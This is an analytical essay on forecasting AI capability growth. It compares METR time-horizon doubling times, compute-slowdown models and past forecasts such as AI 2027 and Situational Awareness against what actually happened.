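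On 20 November 2026, METR published an updated measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

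### Which part of the curve to extend

The forecaster still has to decide where the trend begins. METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time for each of three starting dates. The last column of the table extrapolates each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, to the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Forecast for Astra |
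|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 15 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 48 hours |

All three rows use the same measure and method, yet after one year the highest forecast is almost five times the lowest. After three years it would be about 100 times the lowest (5,000x growth versus 48x). A critic can fairly say that the choice of window determines the forecast.

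A working week is about 40 hours, so the window since 2024 came closest. This is only a rough check, because METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks and the figure for Astra is second-hand. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Changing the tasks can affect the estimated doubling time as much as changing the time window. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or 10x growth a year. With the newer set, it was 89 days, or 17x a year. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

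A forecaster who starts the line in 2024 needs a reason to think something changed then. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in their capability scores and found one around April 2024. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran the same search on simulated data with no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average.

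The cause is also uncertain. Reasoning models are the usual explanation, but OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several months after the estimated break. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, divided the METR data by year and got doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He thought the data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to nearly the old pace.

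METR fits an exponential because it described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. An S-curve, which eventually levels off, looks like an exponential in its early part, so small changes in the data would give very different ceilings if one were fitted. The past trend therefore can't show whether or where growth will stop.

Recent data on the two measures at least agree with each other. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that Epoch AI puts progress at 14 index points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. According to Naam, about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that ratio, the two rates imply doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months. These are close to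 METR's figure of 3.6 months, partly because both measures rely on tests with checkable answers.

### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested the method by hiding the later data. They extended the trend in their capability scores from the start of September 2024 and compared the forecast with the following year's scores. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

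They chose this date because it was unfavourable, just before a new training method arrived, and the forecast still did fairly well. One date and one year are not much evidence, though, and a small error on this scale can be a large one in hours. A forecaster who had used only the slope from before April 2024, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 that June, would have predicted about 2.2 for the release of GPT-5. The actual score was 2.65. In the team's conversion from capability to time horizon, that gap is a factor of about five:

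time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The conversion fits past models well, with an R² of 0.85, but it makes long forecasts very sensitive to small changes in the score. Ho and colleagues extend their trend to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028 and give a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of continuous work. Stating such forecasts in hours is safer because "weeks" can mean either.

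### What happens if compute slows down

A capability trend contains no information about why it has lasted. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link it back to the inputs. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows the research equation of Charles Jones with compute for experiments as its only input. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, then:

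growth rate of time horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth rate of R&D compute

Here *e* is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, with methods held fixed, and *r* is the returns to research. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *e* at 0.454 and use an *r* of 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. If R&D compute grows 4x a year, the formula gives a horizon doubling time of 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run trend. If it grows 2x a year, half the rate in logarithmic terms, the doubling time is 13.6 months.

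They then applied this relationship to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks about seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delay is longer at 80% because more of the required doublings fall in the slow period. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, each remaining doubling adds 7 months of delay, so four doublings add 28 months and twelve add 84.

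Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *e* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's size matched its training data. The curve still flattened slightly at the top. If this flattening is real, the delay in reaching one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

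The assumption that compute is the only input to research is more doubtful. It implies that AI systems doing the work of researchers cannot speed up progress by themselves, which rules out the feedback many forecasters expect. Adding human researchers as an input changes the forecast little. If the growth of compute halved while staff numbers kept growing at their recent rate, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

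Recent progress also fits the formula badly. For horizons to double every 3.6 months, R&D compute would have to grow almost 14x a year. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3x a year, which buys roughly 4.5x more computing each year. Something else must have contributed, such as the move to reasoning training or AI's help with research. If these gains continue, a slowdown in compute will cause less delay than Whitfill and colleagues calculate. But if reasoning training was a one-off gain, their warning still applies, and forecasts that extend the trend since 2024 will be far too optimistic.

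The evidence from Anthropic is also divided. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of it by faster growth in spending and other inputs. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. However, METR was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times during its investigation.

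### Forecasts with a result

Some well-known forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Participants estimated, among other things, the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

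The Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt extrapolated scaling and benchmark trends in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counted half an order of magnitude of growth a year from compute and another half from better algorithms. He expected further gains from what he called unhobbling, which means letting models make better use of abilities they already have.

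*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described time horizons growing faster than exponentially. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt more cautiously predicted that they would double every 170 days for the next two years.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Panels' judgement | 8.6% (experts) and 2.3% (superforecasters) chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
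| Steinhardt, June 2023 | Trends in scaling and benchmarks | Superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics by 2030 | Not yet due; mathematics has advanced furthest |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Counting orders of magnitude | Training compute up 3.2x a year; AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Compute up about 2.5x a year to Astra; the job is not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Faster-than-exponential time horizons | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
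| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The same | 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | Reached in early 2026 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 170-day doublings | 11–18 hours at the release of Astra | About 40 hours |

The compute figure for Astra assumes the rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Aschenbrenner's first prediction may have been more accurate than it looks. He was also right that unhobbling would matter, since reasoning training fits his description of it. The range for Greenblatt comes from METR's two estimates for GPT-5, one for each set of tasks.

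The two predictions from *AI 2027* show how quickly the assessment of a forecast can change. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the scenario's curve and saw no way for any model to reach four hours that year. None did, but according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours early the next year. The scenario was off by a few months, a much smaller error than the commenter's reasoning from the latest model would have produced.

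Models have since fallen behind the scenario's chart, which predicted that they would by now complete tasks that take months. But the scenario may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, notes that a twofold acceleration of research at Anthropic would be several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. It also reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15–1.3x in 2026.

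Greenblatt's case shows the danger of updating on a short period. Early in 2025 he thought an eight-hour time horizon was plausible by the summer. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release. Progress over the next year was much faster than he had predicted in his revised forecast.

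*metr time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown, but the prediction also covers 2027.

### Wrong inputs and wrong links

These forecasts failed at different points. OpenAI's 2018 extrapolation was wrong about an input, compute, which could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Aschenbrenner's error about compute was small by comparison.

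The forecasting panels underestimated how much ability a given set of inputs would produce. They could have predicted compute perfectly and still given Olympiad gold a low probability, because few people in 2022 foresaw what reasoning training would do. Erdil's benchmark forecasts for 2025 overestimated how much ability the inputs would produce. Finnveden's averages stayed close to trend, but they covered tests on which earlier models had already made some progress.

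Erdil (2025) trusts extrapolation only for tasks like these in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. To show what extrapolation misses, he reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table leaves out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions.

Erdil finds the same mistake in economics. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write down the procedure, an expectation that deep learning soon disproved. In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil thinks this describes the effect of slightly better versions of the language models of the time. The estimate can't be scored until the ten years are over.

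For abilities that no model has, Erdil suggests reasoning from the human brain. He assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's takes at least the compute the field has already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP) and at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP, the upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. If the field's total compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives up to a 20% chance of finding such algorithms by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says that the true figure should be significantly higher. The calculation doesn't depend on current benchmarks, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumed range.

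### Longer tasks on the test than at work

A forecast can also predict the test score correctly but still mislead people about real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

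If we fit METR's curve to these figures, taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. That growth is not much slower than on METR's tasks, but 2.2 hours is only about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for Astra.

The same fit gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. The October value matches Naam's estimate, and the small rise supports his point that reliable performance on real work has improved much more slowly than the forecasts implied. By October, agents completed many more long tasks but still often failed at short ones. Two forecasters using different success rates could therefore disagree about whether the same company made fast progress over those seven months.

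Both calculations are rough. Two groups of tasks barely determine a curve, and 16 minutes lies far outside their range. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

Success depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a similar weakness in judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Because benchmarks mostly reward checkable answers, the gap between performance on tests and performance at real work could persist even if both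 keep improving.

### The forecasts people remember

The table of scored forecasts is a biased sample, because people remember forecasts that were bold, came from prominent authors or turned out well. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is still famous because it now looks possible. Few people mention the economist Robin Hanson's 2012 estimate. He asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI would take a century or more.

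Forecasters also choose what to predict and how precisely. Greenblatt gave a doubling time that anyone could check, so he risked being clearly wrong. A 2025 forecast that AI would advance quickly but unevenly cannot be wrong, but it is too vague to help anyone make a decision.

Surveys avoid some of this selection because many people answer the same question, but the answers are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The date for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same, was 2116. Wording alone could shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

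A fairer record would need forecasts registered before the result was known, including the ones that nobody found interesting. A forecaster can start such a record privately by back-testing. This means fitting the method to data up to 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, comparing each forecast with what happened the following year, and using the size of the misses as the error range for the next forecast.
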